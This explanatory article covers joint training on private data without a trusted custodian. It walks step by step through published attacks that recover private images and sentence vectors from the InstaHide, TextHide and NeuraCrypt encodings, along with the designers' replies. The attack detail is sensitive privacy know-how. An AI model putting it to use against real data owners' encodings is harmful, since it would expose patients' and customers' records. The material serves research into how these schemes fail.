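# Training models jointly on private data without a trusted third party

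## Why would data owners train a model together without a trusted third party?

Joint training on private data means building one machine-learning model from records that several organisations hold separately and cannot show each other. Hospitals with patient scans are the standard example, but banks looking for fraud and companies with customer files are in much the same position. The simplest arrangement would be for these data owners to give their records to a trusted third party, an outside body they all accept, which would train the model and send it back. Often the owners cannot agree on one, or the law makes the transfer too difficult, or nobody wants all the records in one place. Cryptographers have studied since the 1980s how parties can compute a joint result without such a body. Over the past decade, machine-learning researchers have added methods that take less computing, but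 several of these turned out to protect the data much less well.

Collagen VI–related dystrophies, a group of rare inherited muscle diseases, show why data owners might train a model together. Doctors diagnose them partly from microscope images of a patient's skin cells, in which a fluorescent stain marks the protein collagen VI. The more common mutations fall into three groups that are hard to tell apart by eye. *Training Together, Diagnosing Better* (Brull, Aguti and colleagues, 2025) describes an effort to train a model to distinguish them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had 300 images, and University College London had 31, including only five from one of the three mutation groups. The two collections together covered 90 patients, and restrictions at both sites prevented the images from being moved.

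Numbers like these are normal for rare diseases. The European Union has special rules for medicines against serious conditions that affect no more than 5 in 10,000 people, according to the European Commission's *Rare diseases* page. A hospital that serves 400,000 people would have at most 200 patients with such a condition, and many of them will never have had the scan in question.

### What training does with the records

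A model here is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A record is one item of data, such as a scan, a patient's file or a bank transfer. Its label is the answer an expert has attached to it, such as "healthy" or the name of a mutation group. Training usually starts from roughly random parameters. A computer runs a record through the function, compares the output with the label, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It does this for all the records, usually many times. The result is a set of parameter values. Whoever trained the model then tests it on records not used in training.

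A model trained on few records can overfit, which means it fits chance features of those records and does well on them but badly on new data. This problem comes up in *Deep learning in the early diagnosis of acute aortic dissection*, a review about tears in the wall of the body's main artery, where large collections of scans are also hard to get.

Training together can give a model more varied data as well as more data. Another group had earlier trained a model on collagen VI images from a single institution to distinguish only between patients and healthy people. On that institution's images, it had an F1 score of 0.95, a measure between 0 and 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. When Brull and colleagues ran the model on the NIH images, the score fell to 0.69. The two sites had used different microscopes and settings, and more images from the first microscope would probably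 not have helped much. Images from other sites might have helped more. The model that the NIH and University College London trained jointly did beat what either could train alone, although the test set held only 24 images.

### Why one custodian is hard to find

Data owners who all accept the same custodian should probably pool their data there. Pooling is technically better, as Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*. Whoever runs the pool can shuffle records from all sites together, spot systematic differences between hospitals' data, and combine cases that occur only once or twice at each site. The obstacles to pooling are legal, commercial and security-related.

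Two laws come up in nearly every paper on the subject. HIPAA, the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, governs how hospitals and insurers handle health information, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data in the European Union. The literature is a little imprecise about how far these laws restrict pooling data. *InstaHide* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020), which proposes an encoding for images, says that sending records to a central server "may violate" them. *NeuraCrypt* (Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues, 2021), which proposes another, says that they greatly complicate datasets that span several institutions. Brull and colleagues describe central pooling as typically prohibited, which is too strong, because HIPAA lets a hospital release records for research if patients authorise it or if the hospital removes the identifying details,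 and the GDPR has legal grounds for research too. The laws do make pooling slow and expensive, since each owner has to satisfy its own lawyers and ethics board, and a project with ten owners may need a great many separate agreements.

Rivalry also discourages owners from pooling their data. *Putting the I in AML*, a review of AI in leukaemia, lists it alongside privacy law and institutional governance, and Ellrott and colleagues mention samples that owners hold back for competitive reasons. Rivalry is an even greater obstacle for banks, because they compete partly on their transaction records, and a custodian acceptable to all of them would hold the records of competing banks.

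Giving data to a third party also means that a single breach can expose records from many owners. Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims in the United States and holds records for many providers and insurers, suffered a ransomware attack in early 2024. According to the *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions* from the US Department of Health and Human Services, the company's count of people affected was approximately 192.7 million as of July 31, 2025, which is more than half the US population.

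An honest custodian can also lose data without a break-in, even when the people in the data have consented to its use. UK Biobank, a charity that holds health data on half a million volunteers for research, is about as close to a working trusted third party as medicine has. In April 2026, three listings on a Chinese consumer marketplace offered its data for sale. Researchers were supposed to analyse the data on the charity's own platform and take out only their results, but no system checked whether the files they took out contained rows of data on individual participants. The data got out through people whom approved researchers had let in. For two of the listings, the hospitals concerned told the charity that someone outside the approved project had used a registered researcher's account (UK Biobank, *Oversight Committee Report*, 2026). The minister Ian Murray told Parliament that at least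 one listing appeared to cover all the volunteers, though the data held no names or addresses (Murray, *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, 2026). The charity believes that nobody bought the data.

### Four ways to do without one

Data owners can publish encodings of their records. Each owner uses secret random choices, which serve as its key, to transform its records into a form that people cannot read but on which a model can still be trained directly. The owner then puts the encodings online or hands them over. Standard training software runs on the encodings as it would on ordinary data, and a hospital can deposit them once, for developers it has never met. Yala and colleagues regard this one-time deposit as the main advantage over methods that keep every owner involved. For the scheme to be useful, a model trained on the encodings should be nearly as accurate as one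 trained on the originals. The owners need not trust any person, but they must trust that nobody will ever find a way to undo the encoding, since they cannot withdraw a published copy.

Data owners can instead use federated learning, in which each owner trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares only the changes to the parameters. A coordinating server averages these changes and returns an improved model, and the cycle repeats. The owners must trust whoever sees the changes not to reconstruct their records from them.

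A third possibility is to compute on data that stay hidden throughout. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to each other, and homomorphic encryption allows calculation on data while they remain encrypted. Both are slow for large models. With multi-party computation, the owners must trust that the parties running the protocol will not all collude against them, and with homomorphic encryption, that the key holder will decrypt only the final result.

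Lastly, the owners can send encrypted records to a computer whose processor decrypts them only in a sealed-off area that the people who run the machine cannot reach. The owners must then trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody with access to the machine finds a flaw in the chip.

### Adversaries and attacks

An adversary is anyone who tries to learn about the private records from what the owners share. The adversary may be one of the owners, a server operator, or anyone who downloads the encodings once they are online.

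A curious adversary follows the protocol but keeps everything it receives and studies it afterwards, as an administrator of the coordinating server might. A cheating adversary also departs from the protocol when that helps. Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) describe such a case in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* Two hospitals each send one encoded dataset to an aggregator, which is supposed to train a single model on both. The aggregator makes up a third dataset, encodes it, and trains again on the first hospital's encoding together with the made-up one. It can repeat this as often as it likes, and each run yields another model that depends on the first hospital's records and that the hospital never agreed to. The paper grants that this looks fairly harmless, but each extra model can reveal more about the same private records.

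A slow attack can still be a threat. An adversary may need to succeed only once and can wait, whereas owners encode data all the time and need encoding to take little computation. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues follow the custom in cryptography and count any attack as efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

The distinguishing attack recovers the least information. It identifies which of two candidate records an owner encoded. Suppose the adversary has chest X-rays of two people, both labeled "pneumonia". The owner tosses a coin to choose one and encodes it, and the adversary guesses from the encoding which one it was. Blind guessing is right half the time, so the adversary's advantage is its success rate minus one half. If it guesses correctly in 60 rounds out of 100, its advantage is about 0.1. The X-rays need the same label because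 a scheme may publish its labels, and the adversary could then tell a sick patient from a healthy one without learning anything from the encoding. A good distinguisher can help determine whether a particular person's scan is in a dataset, and being in a cancer clinic's dataset reveals something about that person's health.

In a matching attack, the adversary has a set of original records and a shuffled set of their encodings, and has to pair them up. This was the public challenge that accompanied NeuraCrypt, and *NeuraCrypt is not private* (Carlini, Garg and colleagues, 2021) explains the scoring. Three scans and three encodings can be paired in six ways. One is entirely right, three get a single pair right, and two get none, so a blind guess gets one pair right on average. That average is the same for any number of scans, and the chance of getting ten or more right by luck is at most about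 one in 3.6 million. An adversary who correctly pairs even 50 scans out of 10,000 has therefore found a real leak.

A reconstruction attack recovers a close copy of a private record. For example, an adversary might turn an encoding that looks like coloured noise into a picture in which a radiologist would recognise the original X-ray. What counts as close depends on the kind of data. An X-ray recovered with a sideways shift of a few pixels may differ a good deal from the original pixel by pixel, yet it still gives away everything. Reconstruction is the hardest of the three attacks to carry out, so a scheme that resists only reconstruction offers very little privacy. Carlini and colleagues (2020) call resistance to reconstruction arguably the weakest form of privacy one could expect.

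### Hiding the data and limiting the result

Carlini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of privacy that are often confused, physical and functional. A protocol has physical privacy if dishonest participants, even if they collude and break the protocol's rules, learn nothing about the honest owners' records beyond what they could infer from the final output alone. Functional privacy concerns how much the final output, such as the trained model, reveals about those records.

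A protocol can have either kind of privacy without the other. Suppose two hospitals use secure computation to add up their numbers of deaths after a certain operation. Neither sees the other's figure during the computation, so physical privacy is perfect, but each can subtract its own number from the total to get the other's exactly. The extreme case in the paper is a protocol that outputs everyone's training data, which still counts as physically private. Now suppose the hospitals instead send their raw files to one server, which trains a model with differential privacy and publishes only the model. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the output, so the public learns very little about any patient, but the server's operator can read every file.

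Encodings do not allow the two-step analysis used for secure computation, in which one first proves that the protocol hides the inputs and then asks what the output gives away. If each owner sends a single message and anyone may do the training, the aggregator can always use the trick with the made-up dataset, and Carlini and colleagues conclude that no such scheme has physical privacy unless the learning task is trivial. One therefore has to ask how much each encoding leaks by itself. This helps the owners in one way, because if an encoding leaks little, so does every model trained on it. Since each owner encodes its data alone, the other participants also cannot increase the leak by cheating.

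## Can mixing images together hide them?

The best-known encoding for images blends each private picture with several others and then randomly flips the signs of its pixel values. Huang and colleagues at Princeton proposed it in 2020 under the name InstaHide. It seemed to lower accuracy by a few points and add almost no computing. By the time it took second place in that year's Bell Labs Prize, Carlini and colleagues had already recovered the private images from a test set that Huang's group had released as a challenge.

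InstaHide takes its name from instance hiding, a cryptographic trick from the 1980s. Suppose Alice wants a powerful computer to calculate f(x), where f is a linear function, without revealing x. She picks a random number r for which she already knows f(r), asks for f(x + r), and subtracts f(r). If all the arithmetic is modulo a prime, x + r is equally likely to be any value and reveals nothing about x. InstaHide also adds something random to the input, but pixel values are ordinary numbers, so a bright spot in one photograph still tends to show in the sum.

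The other ingredient is Mixup, a common way to get more training examples from the same data. Mixup blends two training images, say 60% bird and 40% aeroplane, and labels the result "0.6 bird, 0.4 aeroplane". Training on these blends often makes a model better at recognising unblended images.

### How InstaHide encodes an image

To encode a private image A, the owner picks another private image B at random and then k − 2 images from a large public collection such as ImageNet, a standard set of over a million photographs. The number k is therefore the total in the blend, and Huang and colleagues recommend 4, 5 or 6. The owner draws k random weights that add up to one, multiplies each image by its weight, and adds the results together pixel by pixel. It then tosses a coin for every pixel value and, on tails, multiplies that value by −1. As a formula:

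encoding = s ∘ (w₁A + w₂B + w₃P₁ + … + wₖPₖ₋₂)

Here the P's are the public images, the w's are the weights, s is a list of random +1s and −1s, and ∘ means multiplying position by position. The owner computes the new label as w₁ times the label of A plus w₂ times the label of B. The public images don't affect the label.

Suppose k = 4, and consider only three pixels of each image. The owner has already shifted all pixel values to centre on zero, so dark pixels are negative and bright ones positive. Let A be (0.8, −0.9, 0.2) and B be (−0.2, 0.6, 0.4), let the public images be (0.5, −0.5, −0.5) and (−0.6, 0.1, 0.3), and let the weights be 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The first pixel of the blend is 0.32 − 0.06 + 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.30, and the other two are −0.27 and 0.13. If the coin tosses give (−1, −1, +1), the owner publishes (−0.30, 0.27, 0.13). If A shows pneumonia and B is healthy, the label is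 "0.4 pneumonia, 0.3 healthy".

The choice of images, the weights and the signs form the key, and the owner never uses a key twice. Training typically makes 50 or 100 passes through the data, and the owner re-encodes every image for each pass. With 50 passes, each private image ends up in about 100 encodings, half of them as the main image and half as a random partner for another image. Huang and colleagues recommended re-encoding because the variety improves accuracy and because they expected it to hinder attacks, but it turned out to be the scheme's main weakness.

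### What it cost in accuracy

Huang and colleagues tested InstaHide on four standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (tiny colour photographs in 10 and 100 categories) and ImageNet. Encoding added less than 5% to the training time. The figures below are percentages of test images that the model classified correctly.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
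| No encoding | 99.5 | 94.8 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| InstaHide, private images only, k = 4 | 98.2 | 91.4 | 73.2 | 72.6 |
| InstaHide with public images, k = 4 | 98.1 | 90.3 | 72.8 | not tested |
| InstaHide with public images, k = 6 | 97.4 | 89.6 | 72.1 | not tested |
| Differentially private training | 98.1 | 72.0 | no result | no result |

In the InstaHide rows, the owner also makes ten encodings of each test image and averages the model's predictions on them. This makes little difference on small images but is essential on ImageNet, where a model trained on encodings classified only 1.4% of unencoded test images correctly.

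The gap between 89.6% and 72.0% on CIFAR-10 was a large part of InstaHide's appeal. However, differential privacy comes with a proof, while InstaHide had only an argument that breaking it would take too long.

### The case for its security

Huang and colleagues themselves showed that blending alone does not hide much. Suppose an adversary multiplies two images pixel by pixel and adds up the products. If the images are unrelated, the positive and negative products roughly cancel, but if one is a blend that contains the other, the sum is large. The adversary can therefore test every image in the public collection against a blend, identify the ones it contains, and subtract them. The work grows only in proportion to the size of the collection. The adversary can also use the same sum to tell whether two blends share a private image.

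Random sign flips prevent this calculation, so the scheme's security depended on them. The argument for its security was that an adversary would have two options. It could guess the signs, which for an image with d pixel values means up to 2ᵈ possibilities, where d is several thousand. Or it could try every combination of k − 2 public images, which for a collection of about ten million means some 10¹⁴ combinations at k = 4 and 10²⁸ at k = 6. The argument supported the second estimate by comparison with the vector subset sum problem, in which one is given a long list of vectors and the sum of a secret few, and must find which few were added. Computer scientists have good reason to think that the worst cases of this problem are slow to solve.

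Huang and colleagues acknowledged that photographs are not worst cases and that they were not aiming for the strength of ordinary encryption. They tested how well the scheme protected real images by attacking it themselves. Florian Tramèr, who later helped break the scheme, had suggested guessing the missing signs with a generative adversarial network. Such a network is trained to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Their version corrected only half of the flipped signs, which left about a quarter of all pixel values wrong, too many for the attack on plain blends to work. Mark Braverman suggested comparing the squares of pixel values, which sign flips cannot change. This narrowed down the public images slightly at k = 4 and hardly at all at k = 6.

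These tests all tried to undo the signs or to find the public images. The attack that succeeded did neither.

### Why the attack worked

Flipping a number's sign doesn't change its absolute value. In the example above, dropping the minus signs from the published values (−0.30, 0.27, 0.13) gives (0.30, 0.27, 0.13), the exact absolute values of the blended pixels before the coin tosses. The flips destroy only one bit of information per pixel value. A footnote in the InstaHide paper describes random flipping as equivalent to keeping only the absolute value. The 2ᵈ possible masks therefore provide no protection, because an adversary can work with absolute values without knowing the mask.

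In the next step of their attack, Carlini and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether two encodings share a private image. The adversary needs no private data to train it. It can encode public photographs with its own keys, so it knows which encodings share an image. The network was right 91% of the time on pairs it had not seen.

On its own, a recogniser that is 91% accurate would not be much use. In a set of 5,000 encodings made from 100 private images, only about one pair in 25 shares a private image. If the recogniser is equally accurate on both kinds of pair, its false matches outnumber the true ones by more than two to one. But the adversary can combine results from many pairs. Given a group of 50 encodings that share a private image, another encoding that contains the image will match about nine tenths of them, while one that doesn't will match only about a tenth. The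 attack uses this difference to build 100 groups, one per private image. A second network then compares each encoding with four members of a group at once, which raises the accuracy to 96%. Finally, the attack assigns every encoding to exactly two groups and makes all groups the same size. It can do this because InstaHide mixes two private images into every encoding and uses each private image equally often.

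Now the adversary has about 100 encodings of each private image, and it can average out everything else. Suppose a private image A has a very bright pixel in one corner. Blends that contain A tend to be far from zero in that corner and closer to zero where A is mid-grey. Averaging the absolute values over A's group therefore gives a noisy but recognisable picture of A.

The full attack does better by solving equations. The published labels contain the weights of the private images, so "0.4 pneumonia, 0.3 healthy" reveals w₁ and w₂. When both images have the same label, only the sum is visible, and the attack assumes that the weights are equal. Each pixel position then has 100 unknown values, one per private image, and 5,000 equations. Each equation adds two of the unknowns, multiplied by their known weights, to an unknown contribution from the public images. The result is known except for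 its sign. The attack searches for the 100 values that leave the smallest unexplained remainder, choosing whichever sign makes the remainder smaller in each equation.

The public images are only noise in this calculation. The adversary never identifies them, so the estimate of 10²⁸ combinations is for a task the attack doesn't perform.

### The challenge

The InstaHide Challenge consisted of 5,000 encodings of 100 private images, made at the strongest recommended setting, k = 6. Huang and colleagues released it to encourage stronger attacks, and said an attack would succeed if it substantially recovered a significant fraction of the originals. Carlini and colleagues recovered all 100 in under an hour, not counting the time to train the networks, which need to be trained only once. The recovered images look nearly the same as the originals, with some visual noise. The attack worked equally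 well on encodings of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, without adjustment.

Only the Princeton group had the challenge's original images, so Carlini and colleagues needed a second, unrelated attack to check their result. The InstaHide software made its random choices with an ordinary random-number generator that was not designed for security and had only about four billion possible starting points. Carlini and colleagues tried them all in a little over an hour on 100 processor cores and recovered the signs and weights exactly. The images they obtained this way served as the reference for the main attack. They point out that a better generator would have fixed this flaw but would not have stopped the main attack. The second attack would also have been impossible, they note, if InstaHide had published only absolute values, so adding random signs made the scheme slightly weaker.

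These results are limited to images of 32 by 32 pixels, far smaller than a medical scan. But the reasoning about signs and averages does not depend on size, and larger images might well give a recogniser more information.

### More images in the blend, fewer encodings

Carlini and colleagues examined two settings that were supposed to make the scheme more secure. Raising one of them, k, puts more public images into each blend. Their attack treats the public images as random noise with a bell-shaped distribution, and a sum of many images fits that distribution better than a sum of four. They report that reconstruction improves as k grows and that InstaHide stays broken even beyond k = 100. They give no success rates for these larger values, so the claim rests mostly on the noise argument, which is a good one. Larger k also lowers accuracy, so an owner would have little reason to try it.

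An owner could instead publish a single encoding of each image, which leaves nothing to group or average. The attack on this version needed a much better-informed adversary, one who knew what kind of images were private and what kind were public and who had the complete set of public images. The test blended each of 100 CIFAR-10 images with three others from a known set of 9,900. A generative adversarial network first restored the signs, in most cases successfully. The attack then searched the known set for the images most similar to the blend and subtracted them one at a time. It found all three in 69% of cases and at least two in 85%. When it found all three, subtracting them left a nearly perfect copy of the private image.

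These conditions favored the adversary. InstaHide as designed blends each private image with a second one, which is in no public collection, and with random crops from over a million public photographs. A single encoding seems safe only if the "public" images are in effect secret. Publishing one encoding per image also lowers InstaHide's accuracy, because much of it comes from training on many different blends of each image. For plain blending without sign flips, Huang and colleagues found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about 20 points when each image appeared in only one blend.

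### The authors' reply

Huang and colleagues added a response to later versions of their paper and noted that the security analysis might need revising. They respond more fully in *How to allow deep learning on your data without revealing your data* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020), a set of talk slides updated in 2021. There they accept that security based on subset sum does not seem to hold when many encodings of the same image are available, and they replace their original conjecture with a weaker one, that the work of recovering n private images grows faster than n³.

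Their main objection to the attack is its running time. They estimate that attacking the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 would take more than 2,000 hours on a graphics processor. At 2,000 hours, a hundred rented processors would finish in about a day. By the cryptographic standard that Carlini and colleagues follow, a cubic running time is efficient, so the attack counts as a break.

Their better point is that nobody knows whether the attack gives correct results on large collections. With 50,000 private images, only about one pair of encodings in 12,500 shares a source, so a recogniser that is wrong 9% of the time would find far more false matches than true ones. An adversary would need a much more accurate recogniser. This may protect an owner with a huge collection, but the hospitals that most need to train together have small ones. The two sites in the collagen VI project had only a few hundred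 images between them, not far above the challenge's 100.

The remaining objection is that the attack needs the encodings and their labels, while an adversary in federated learning would see only updates and would first have to recover the encodings from them. Huang and colleagues describe the release of encodings as the most vulnerable setting. They may be right that updates leak less, but relying on federated learning means owners can no longer deposit their encodings just once, which is what makes encodings attractive. Anyone who trains on deposited encodings also needs the labels, and so has everything the attack requires. In 2021 Huang and colleagues still called InstaHide a substantive advance, but as an extra layer inside federated learning, not as a safe way to publish data.

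### The same idea for text

Words cannot be blended like pixels, since there is nothing halfway between "fever" and "fracture", so *TextHide* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020) blends numerical representations of sentences instead. Each owner runs its sentences through BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. The owner then mixes k of these lists, flips signs according to a mask drawn from a private pool, and trains a small classifier on the result. The owners train together by federated learning, so in normal use they share only model updates. In most tests k was 4 and the pool held 256 masks.

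On SST-2, where the model sorts sentences from film reviews into positive and negative, the 2021 slides report 93.6% accuracy without encoding, 92.2% with it, and 91.1% when the owner also mixes in public text. The TextHide paper reports slightly different figures of 92.4%, 91.7% and 91.3%. Across eight language tasks, the average loss was 1.9 points, plus another 2.5 with public text. The loss was largest on the smallest collection, 2,500 sentence pairs in which the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. Accuracy there fell from 72.0% to 65.2%, and to 54.4% with public text, which is not much better than chance.

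To test privacy, Huang and colleagues gave an adversary the complete list of original sentences with their BERT vectors and had it search for the vector closest to each encoding. The search found the right sentence 99% of the time without protection and never with TextHide. It measured closeness by the angle between the two vectors, which TextHide's random sign flips make meaningless. The test did not cover an adversary who drops the signs first, an approach that had worked against InstaHide.

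Xie and Hong (2021) adapted that attack to text in *Reconstruction Attack on Instance Encoding for Language Understanding*. They took absolute values, trained a recogniser (94% accurate), grouped the encodings and solved for the originals. With a single mask, they recovered 88% to 95% of the vectors from 5,000 encodings of 100 sentences. The rate varied by collection and across k values of 2, 4 and 6, with no clear trend as k rose. In a test with up to 4,096 masks, they found that a larger pool slowed the attack but did not protect the data.

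Xie and Hong's adversary has the language model, the public text and access to the collection from which the private sentences come. The only thing it doesn't know is which sentences the owner used. It also sees the encodings, which TextHide's users would not normally send out. It recovers the vector, not the sentence, though Xie and Hong point to existing methods for turning such vectors back into text. So the result is weaker than the one for images, but it still rules out publishing TextHide encodings, because an owner cannot know what an adversary will have collected.

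A year later the same two researchers tried to fix the scheme. In *Differentially Private Instance Encoding against Privacy Attacks* (Xie and Hong, 2022), the owner shortens any vector that exceeds a fixed length, blends as before, and adds random noise instead of flipping signs. The noise is meant to make the encodings differentially private. Xie and Hong report that this can defend against their own attack, with some loss of accuracy.

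The proof has a gap for at least one of the paper's two kinds of noise. It treats the limit on a vector's length as a limit on the sum of the changes to all 768 numbers, but that sum can be up to about 28 times larger. The guarantee for that version is therefore weaker than the paper states. An owner who wanted the stated protection would have to add more noise, and accuracy fell as the noise grew in the paper's experiments.

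## Can a secret random neural network hide the data?

InstaHide was broken because blending is simple arithmetic, and an adversary who collects enough weighted sums can solve for the images in them. In June 2021 Yala and colleagues proposed NeuraCrypt, an encoding with much more complicated arithmetic. Each hospital passes its images through an untrained neural network whose parameters it draws at random and keeps secret, so the network is the key.

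The hospital encodes each X-ray only once, which avoids the repeated encoding that made InstaHide breakable. It uses the same key for its whole dataset, because a model can only learn if the scrambling is consistent. Two X-rays that show an enlarged heart must still have something in common after encoding.

### How NeuraCrypt encodes an X-ray

The hospital cuts an X-ray of 256 by 256 pixels into 256 square patches and runs each patch separately through its random network. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by random weights and adds up the results. Between layers, a step called ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Without this step, the layers would amount to a single layer of multiplying and adding, which is easy to undo. In the accuracy tests, the network had seven layers and turned each patch into 2,048 numbers.

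Next, the hospital adds a position code to each patch. This is a random list of numbers that belongs to one place in the picture, such as the top left corner, and stays the same for every image. The hospital then applies another ReLU and a last random layer, and shuffles the 256 patches into a new order for each image. It publishes the shuffled patches with the original labels.

Suppose a patch has only two pixels, (0.5, 1.0), and the network has one layer before the position code. If that layer's random weights are 1.2 and −0.7 for one output and 0.4 and 0.9 for the other, it gives 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 and 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1. Adding a position code of (−0.4, 0.2) makes this (−0.5, 1.3), and ReLU turns it into (0, 1.3). A last layer with weights 0.5 and 0.7 for one output and −0.9 and 0.4 for the other then gives the published values (0.91, 0.52). The same patch at a place with the position code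 (0.6, −0.3) would be published as (0.81, −0.13).

Shuffling the patches hides their original positions from a human reader, but the position codes leave traces in the numbers that a model can use to learn something about location. The tests used Vision Transformers, neural networks that treat a picture as a collection of patches and do not need them in order. The encoding has eight times as many numbers as the X-ray has pixels, so it has enough room for all the image's detail. The image's protection depends on keeping the key secret.

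### How a model learns from several keys

Two hospitals with different keys would turn the same X-ray into encodings with nothing visible in common. A model can still learn from both because the labels are not encoded. Training pushes the model to give the same answer for an enlarged heart from either hospital. Its earlier layers learn to map both encodings to a common form, and its later layers, which make the diagnosis, learn from both datasets. Each hospital then encodes its new scans with its own key and runs the shared model on them, so neither has to share its key.

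Yala and colleagues tested this on two collections of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR from a hospital in Boston and CheXpert from Stanford, with labels for five conditions. *PEOPL* (Esfahanizadeh, Yala and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by much the same team, gives the full results. The figures below are AUCs averaged over the five conditions and both hospitals' test images. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

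| Training data | Raw X-rays | Encoded X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR only | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| CheXpert only | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Both, with one shared key | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Both, with a separate key each | not applicable | 0.82 |

Encoding did not reduce accuracy here, and separate keys barely reduced it. Combining the sites raised the result by 0.02 for MIMIC-CXR and 0.03 for CheXpert, about as much as with raw data. Most of the gain came from pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), where the AUC rose from 0.72 and 0.71 to 0.77, and from consolidation (fluid or tissue filling the air spaces of the lung). For an enlarged heart, the joint model did slightly worse than the one trained on MIMIC-CXR alone. Repeated runs differed by up to 0.03 on some conditions, so the gain is probably real but small.

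Carlini and colleagues point out that people who contribute nothing can benefit too. Anyone with a poor dataset can encode it with their own key, add it to the published encodings and train a better model on the mixture. Hospitals that publish their data for everyone may not mind, but competing banks probably would.

### From a weak signal to every match

Yala and colleagues set two challenges inviting others to attack the scheme. In the matching challenge, Carlini and colleagues paired all 14,643 CheXpert X-rays with their encodings in under six hours on one machine, using an attack they had developed entirely on ordinary photographs before the challenge came out. On 10,000 of those photographs, the attack also made every match whether the network had 2, 7 or 15 layers, so a deeper network gave no extra protection.

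The attack begins by comparing single patches. As in the attack on InstaHide, the adversary encodes public photographs with its own keys and trains a recogniser on the results, here to judge whether an encoded patch came from a given original patch. The recogniser uses summary statistics of both the patch and the encoding instead of individual pixels, such as the average of the numbers and how widely and unevenly they spread around it. It is right 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

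Combining an image's 256 patches gives a much better test. The adversary does not know the shuffled order, but each original patch must have become one of the encoded ones. The attack therefore finds the best-fitting one-to-one pairing of patches and uses its total score to compare whole images. This comparison is right about 98% of the time.

That is still not accurate enough to match 14,643 images to their encodings. Each original has one true encoding and 14,642 false ones, so a 2% error rate makes nearly 300 false ones look true. When the attack picks the best overall assignment of originals to encodings, it gets only about 2% of them right. But blind guessing would get about one image right in the entire set, so the scheme already leaks information.

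The next stage uses the position codes and doesn't need the originals at first. Patches from the same place in different images carry the same position code, so their encoded numbers tend to rise and fall together. The sum of products that revealed the contents of plain blends therefore also shows which patches come from the same place. The attack takes one encoding as its reference and rearranges the patches of all the others to match. All the encodings then have the same order, but how it relates to the original pictures is still unknown. The 2% of matches that are correct are enough to work this out, because they all fit the same arrangement, while the errors are scattered across many.

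Putting the patches in their proper places raises the share of correct matches to about 50%, and repeating these steps matches the rest. The attack can also recover the key by training its own network to turn the originals into their matched encodings. A single matched image supplies about half a million numbers, and the secret network has roughly 30 million parameters, so about 60 correct pairs are enough to determine it. Training works well even when some pairs are wrong. The adversary can then encode every original itself and look for the identical published encoding, and it can do the same with any image the hospital later encodes with that key.

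### Why a useful encoding gives a signal

The attack would have failed against a truly random function, whose output for each patch has no relation to the patch's content. But no model could have learned from such encodings either. For training to work, similar X-rays must have encodings that are similar in some way a neural network can detect. Carlini and colleagues took this as a hint that other networks could also tell the encodings apart, and they started from there in designing their attack.

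A model's ability to learn from encoded images is only a hint that the encodings reveal private information. In principle, an encoding could keep the diagnosis and erase everything else, so that a model could learn the diagnosis but no one could tell two pneumonia patients apart. But the encoder would need information about which features matter for the diagnosis. NeuraCrypt's random network has no medical information built in, yet models learned to recognise five different conditions from its encodings. The encodings must therefore preserve much of what was in the picture, including much that is specific to one patient.

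### Would the adversary have the originals?

Carlini and colleagues sent a draft to Yala and colleagues, the NeuraCrypt team, and printed their reply in full. Yala and colleagues conceded that the matching challenge had been broken and blamed their use of ReLU. But they considered the challenge a simplified exercise, because a hospital would publish encodings and keep the X-rays, and an adversary who already had all the X-rays would have no reason to attack. They considered their key-recovery challenge more realistic. In that challenge, the adversary has the hospital's encodings and other people's X-rays, knows how hospitals randomly generate their networks, and has to work out the hospital's key. Yala and colleagues had shown that this information is enough to break encoders that only multiply and add, but nobody had used it to break NeuraCrypt.

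Carlini and colleagues answered that cryptographers stopped accepting such a limited adversary decades ago and expect an encryption method to withstand even distinguishing attacks. They added that the ideal security definition in the NeuraCrypt paper would rule out matching if the scheme met it. They also gave the practical reason that anyone can go to the hospital, have a scan and ask for a copy.

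The claim that such an adversary has no motive is too strong. NeuraCrypt publishes its labels unencoded, so an insurer, an earlier hospital or a thief who held named X-rays might learn a patient's later diagnosis by matching the X-rays to their encodings. Yala and colleagues do have a point about the number of originals, since the attack worked with the complete set and few adversaries would have that. They accept that somebody might obtain a few originals, but consider this closer to their key-recovery challenge. In an appendix to their paper, however, they acknowledge that the scheme fails against an adversary who knows which originals belong to which encodings.

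The two teams also disagreed about whether passing the key-recovery challenge would be evidence of privacy. Carlini and colleagues describe an absurd encoding that publishes the original image followed by a string of bits, which a secret random function computes from the image. An adversary trying to imitate this encoder cannot predict the bits for a new image and so scores hardly better than chance, even though the hospital has published all its X-rays. Yala and colleagues called the example incorrect, because in their challenge an adversary also wins by recovering the data. The example works if only imitation of the encoder counts, as in Carlini and colleagues' description of the scoring, but fails if recovered images count too. Carlini and colleagues grant that new rules could fix this, but say their main objection would remain.

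Either way, the example is a criticism of the test, not an attack on NeuraCrypt. Yala and colleagues also said that calling neural-network encoders fundamentally broken required a proof, and Carlini and colleagues pointed to their theorem about the ideal scheme that NeuraCrypt imitates. Carlini and colleagues declined to try the key-recovery challenge, and nobody appears to have published a solution by December 2026. That is weak evidence of safety, since the researchers best placed to solve it did not try. They wrote that a hospital that releases only encodings can use NeuraCrypt safely for now, but warned that a later attack would expose whatever it had published.

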